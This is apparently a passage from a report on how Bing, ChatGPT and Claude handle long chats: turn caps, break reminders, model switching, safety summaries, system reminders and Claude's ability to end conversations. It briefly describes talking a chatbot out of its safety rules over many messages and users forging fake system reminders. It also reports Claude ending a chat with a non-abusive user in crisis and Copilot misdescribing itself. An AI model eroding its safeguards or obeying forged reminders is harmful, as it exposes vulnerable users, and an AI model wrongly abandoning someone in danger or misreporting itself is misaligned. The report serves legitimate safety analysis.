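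Two days later, Microsoft limited each session to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the history so that it would not confuse the model. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is weak support for a five-turn limit, because 50 messages make at least 25 turns, so the figure leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the limit also cut short.

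Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* notes that the cap also made it harder to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules, because doing so usually took a series of messages. It reports that Microsoft stopped Bing from discussing itself at the same time, so an improvement in Bing's behavior would not show how much the shorter sessions contributed.

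Some users missed the chatbot's eccentricities, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Within days, Microsoft acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats back, partly to search more effectively. It now attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" of confusion and began to loosen it. The table shows the main steps in that process.

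| Date | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17, 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1, 2023 | 30 | 300 |
| April 2, 2024 (paying business customers) | No limit | No limit |

The March and June figures come from Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, and Microsoft (2024) announced the last step.

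According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model had sometimes confused its own answers with search results and the user's questions, so Microsoft also began tagging the text to show who had said what. This dealt with one cause of the confusion, and longer sessions became less risky.

Microsoft also added a turn counter and a traffic-light signal so that users could see how close they were to the limit. When it raised the limit to 30 turns, it let people continue conversations that had reached the old limit. These announcements do not include the rate of bad replies at each conversation length, before or after the cap was introduced, so it is unclear from them whether five turns was a better limit than ten.

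Complaints continued after the limit was removed. In *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* (May 2024), Zhamatix complained that Microsoft's business assistant, Copilot, was still cutting off chats at work. When asked why, Copilot answered that each conversation had a maximum number of turns, but it called itself Copilot Pro, a different product. Its explanation may therefore have been wrong, and the user had no good way to check.

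### OpenAI's break reminders and safeguards

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI introduced a pop-up that interrupts long ChatGPT sessions without ending them (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). It tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether it is a good time for a break. Users can click "Keep chatting" to dismiss it. OpenAI presented the pop-up as a way to help people control their time, but did not say how long a session has to last before it appears or whether people take the break. A break can help a tired user, but it does not change the conversation history.

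Three weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Moore and colleagues later measured a similar effect of conversation length in the chat logs of people with delusions.

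One response was to switch models partway through a conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. After users reacted strongly to the switches, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system decides message by message and that a switch is temporary (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The user stays in the same chat, but the model they chose doesn't write that reply. ChatGPT names the active model only when asked.

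When users seem to be planning to harm others, OpenAI's human reviewers can ban the account, and they may contact the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported results for an updated GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a test built from long conversations in which failure was especially likely. On a separate test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's responses followed OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. These scores depend on OpenAI's definition of a good response, and experts don't always agree on one. Clinicians who rated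 responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages, it would raise 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones per 100,000 messages. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. With so many false alarms, sending the flagged message to a more careful model is a much better response than ending the chat.

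OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that, after new training, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A rate above 95% can't rise by half, so the new test was presumably harder than the one from October.

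The May update also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users did not meaningfully prefer ordinary replies written with the summaries or those written without them.

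Bing's cap cleared the history to remove confusion, but starting a new chat can also erase the only sign that a person is in danger. Safety summaries preserve that sign without carrying over the whole conversation. They can still carry over errors, since their factual accuracy scored 4.34 out of 5 in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI uses the summaries only for safety, not for general personalization. That restriction may matter, because Jain and colleagues found that a general profile of the user made several models more agreeable.

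### Anthropic's reminders to Claude

Anthropic addresses some of its reminders to its model, Claude, instead of the user. It publishes the standing instructions that its apps give Claude at the start of each conversation. In the autumn 2025 versions for two models, Anthropic wrote that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations", so a set of reminders may appear at the end of the user's message. This puts the reminders next to the latest request, while the standing instructions may be tens of thousands of tokens back.

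The long-conversation reminder was still in use a year later. In Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 list it among six kinds of reminder and warning that Anthropic may send when a classifier flags a message or "some other condition" applies. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same list on November 9. The reminder's name suggests that length triggers it, but the instructions give no threshold and no evidence on whether it works. Reminders had mixed results in the experiments by Dongre and colleagues and by Kawada.

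A user could write a fake reminder, because the real one arrives inside the user's message. Anthropic tells Claude to treat such text with caution and says its own reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions.

Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, objects that the reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic, and that users can watch it happen. He considers this surveillance and wants safety mechanisms hidden. Codependent AI, a blog about AI companions written in the voice of a chatbot, instead describes the reminder as text that the user never sees, and reports that many people started getting it again in 2026. Neither source establishes how many users were affected, and the two writers may have seen different versions of the product. Hiding the mechanism would not necessarily satisfy users, since ChatGPT's largely invisible model switches also drew strong reactions.

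The November instructions contain another measure against the effects of a long history. On requests related to weapons, Claude must judge the conversation's combined output and stop if it amounts to a weapon design, even if each step seemed small. Anthropic adds that "past assistance is not authorization", an instruction against a dangerous form of anchoring in which a model keeps helping because it has already helped.

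Claude has also told users to go to sleep, though this was not a planned feature. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported in May that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why. Unlike OpenAI's pop-up, this advice appears in the model's own replies, so a user might take it as a judgment about the conversation.

### When Claude ends a chat

Since August 2025, Claude has been able to end some conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the company built this feature for persistent abuse and harmful requests, mainly in case such exchanges could harm the model's welfare. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether the model has welfare. Claude may end a chat only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. The feature was not designed to detect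 confused reasoning, so it is unlikely to help a user whose budget has gone wrong.

The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation but can start another one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, which Anthropic offers so that people don't lose important long conversations. Users can easily roll back an ordinary conversation the same way. A user who notices that Claude misread the fourth message can edit that message, and the new branch will omit everything that came after it.

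Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The announcement does not report how often Claude ends chats, or how often it does so wrongly. For The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a journalist tried to trigger the feature, but Claude kept talking. Claude Opus 4.1 did end a conversation in a test by Sterna and colleagues, in which the simulated user was increasingly psychotic but not abusive. These are single cases, but they suggest that Claude can err both by continuing a chat and by ending one.

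### Fixed limits and targeted measures

Claude users who reach a length limit get an error message with instructions to shorten their message or start a new conversation. On paid plans with a code-running feature switched on, Anthropic automatically summarizes earlier messages. In 2026, Anthropic began sending some queries meant for its stronger Claude Fable models to Claude Opus 5, mainly to prevent misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. It says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It acknowledges that it sometimes reroutes harmless requests, but does not say how often.

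| Measure | Trigger | What the user loses | What happens to the history | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's cap | Number of turns | The rest of the session | Cleared at first; later, users could resume | None on reply quality |
| ChatGPT's break pop-up | Long session | A moment's attention | Unchanged | None |
| ChatGPT's model switch | Sensitive content | The chosen model for that reply | Same chat | None for the switch alone |
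| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Signs of serious danger | Some separation between chats | A short note carries over | 39% to 52% improvement |
| Claude's long-conversation reminder | Threshold not published | Possibly the earlier tone | Reminder added | None |
| Claude's automatic summary | Length | Some earlier detail | Shortened in the same chat | None |
| Claude ending a chat | Persistent abuse, or the user's request | The current thread | User can edit and branch | None |
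| Switch from Fable to Opus | Certain topics | The stronger model's reply | Same chat | Under 5% of sessions |

A fixed limit needs no classifier, and the company does not have to analyze what people write. Users can also plan around it when a counter shows how many turns remain. For a search engine, where most questions take a few turns, the drawbacks may be small.

The same limit is much worse for someone who has spent 30 turns on a contract, or who has just told the chatbot that they want to die. Under Bing's original rule, that person would have had to start a new chat in which the model had no record of the earlier conversation. Keeping the conversation open can also be unsafe, given OpenAI's admission about its safeguards. A company that sets a limit could make an exception when someone seems to be in danger, as Anthropic does for Claude's ability to end chats.

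Targeted measures don't affect most conversations, but the ones in the table detect distress, abuse or dangerous topics. They would miss ordinary mistakes, such as the model's wrong assumption that all prices included tax, or the case of the tenant's 30-day deadline. The measures that could affect such mistakes depend mainly on conversation length, and a summary may preserve the wrong assumption. To address these mistakes, a chat product could offer to open a new conversation with the user's own messages already copied in, and keep the old one available.
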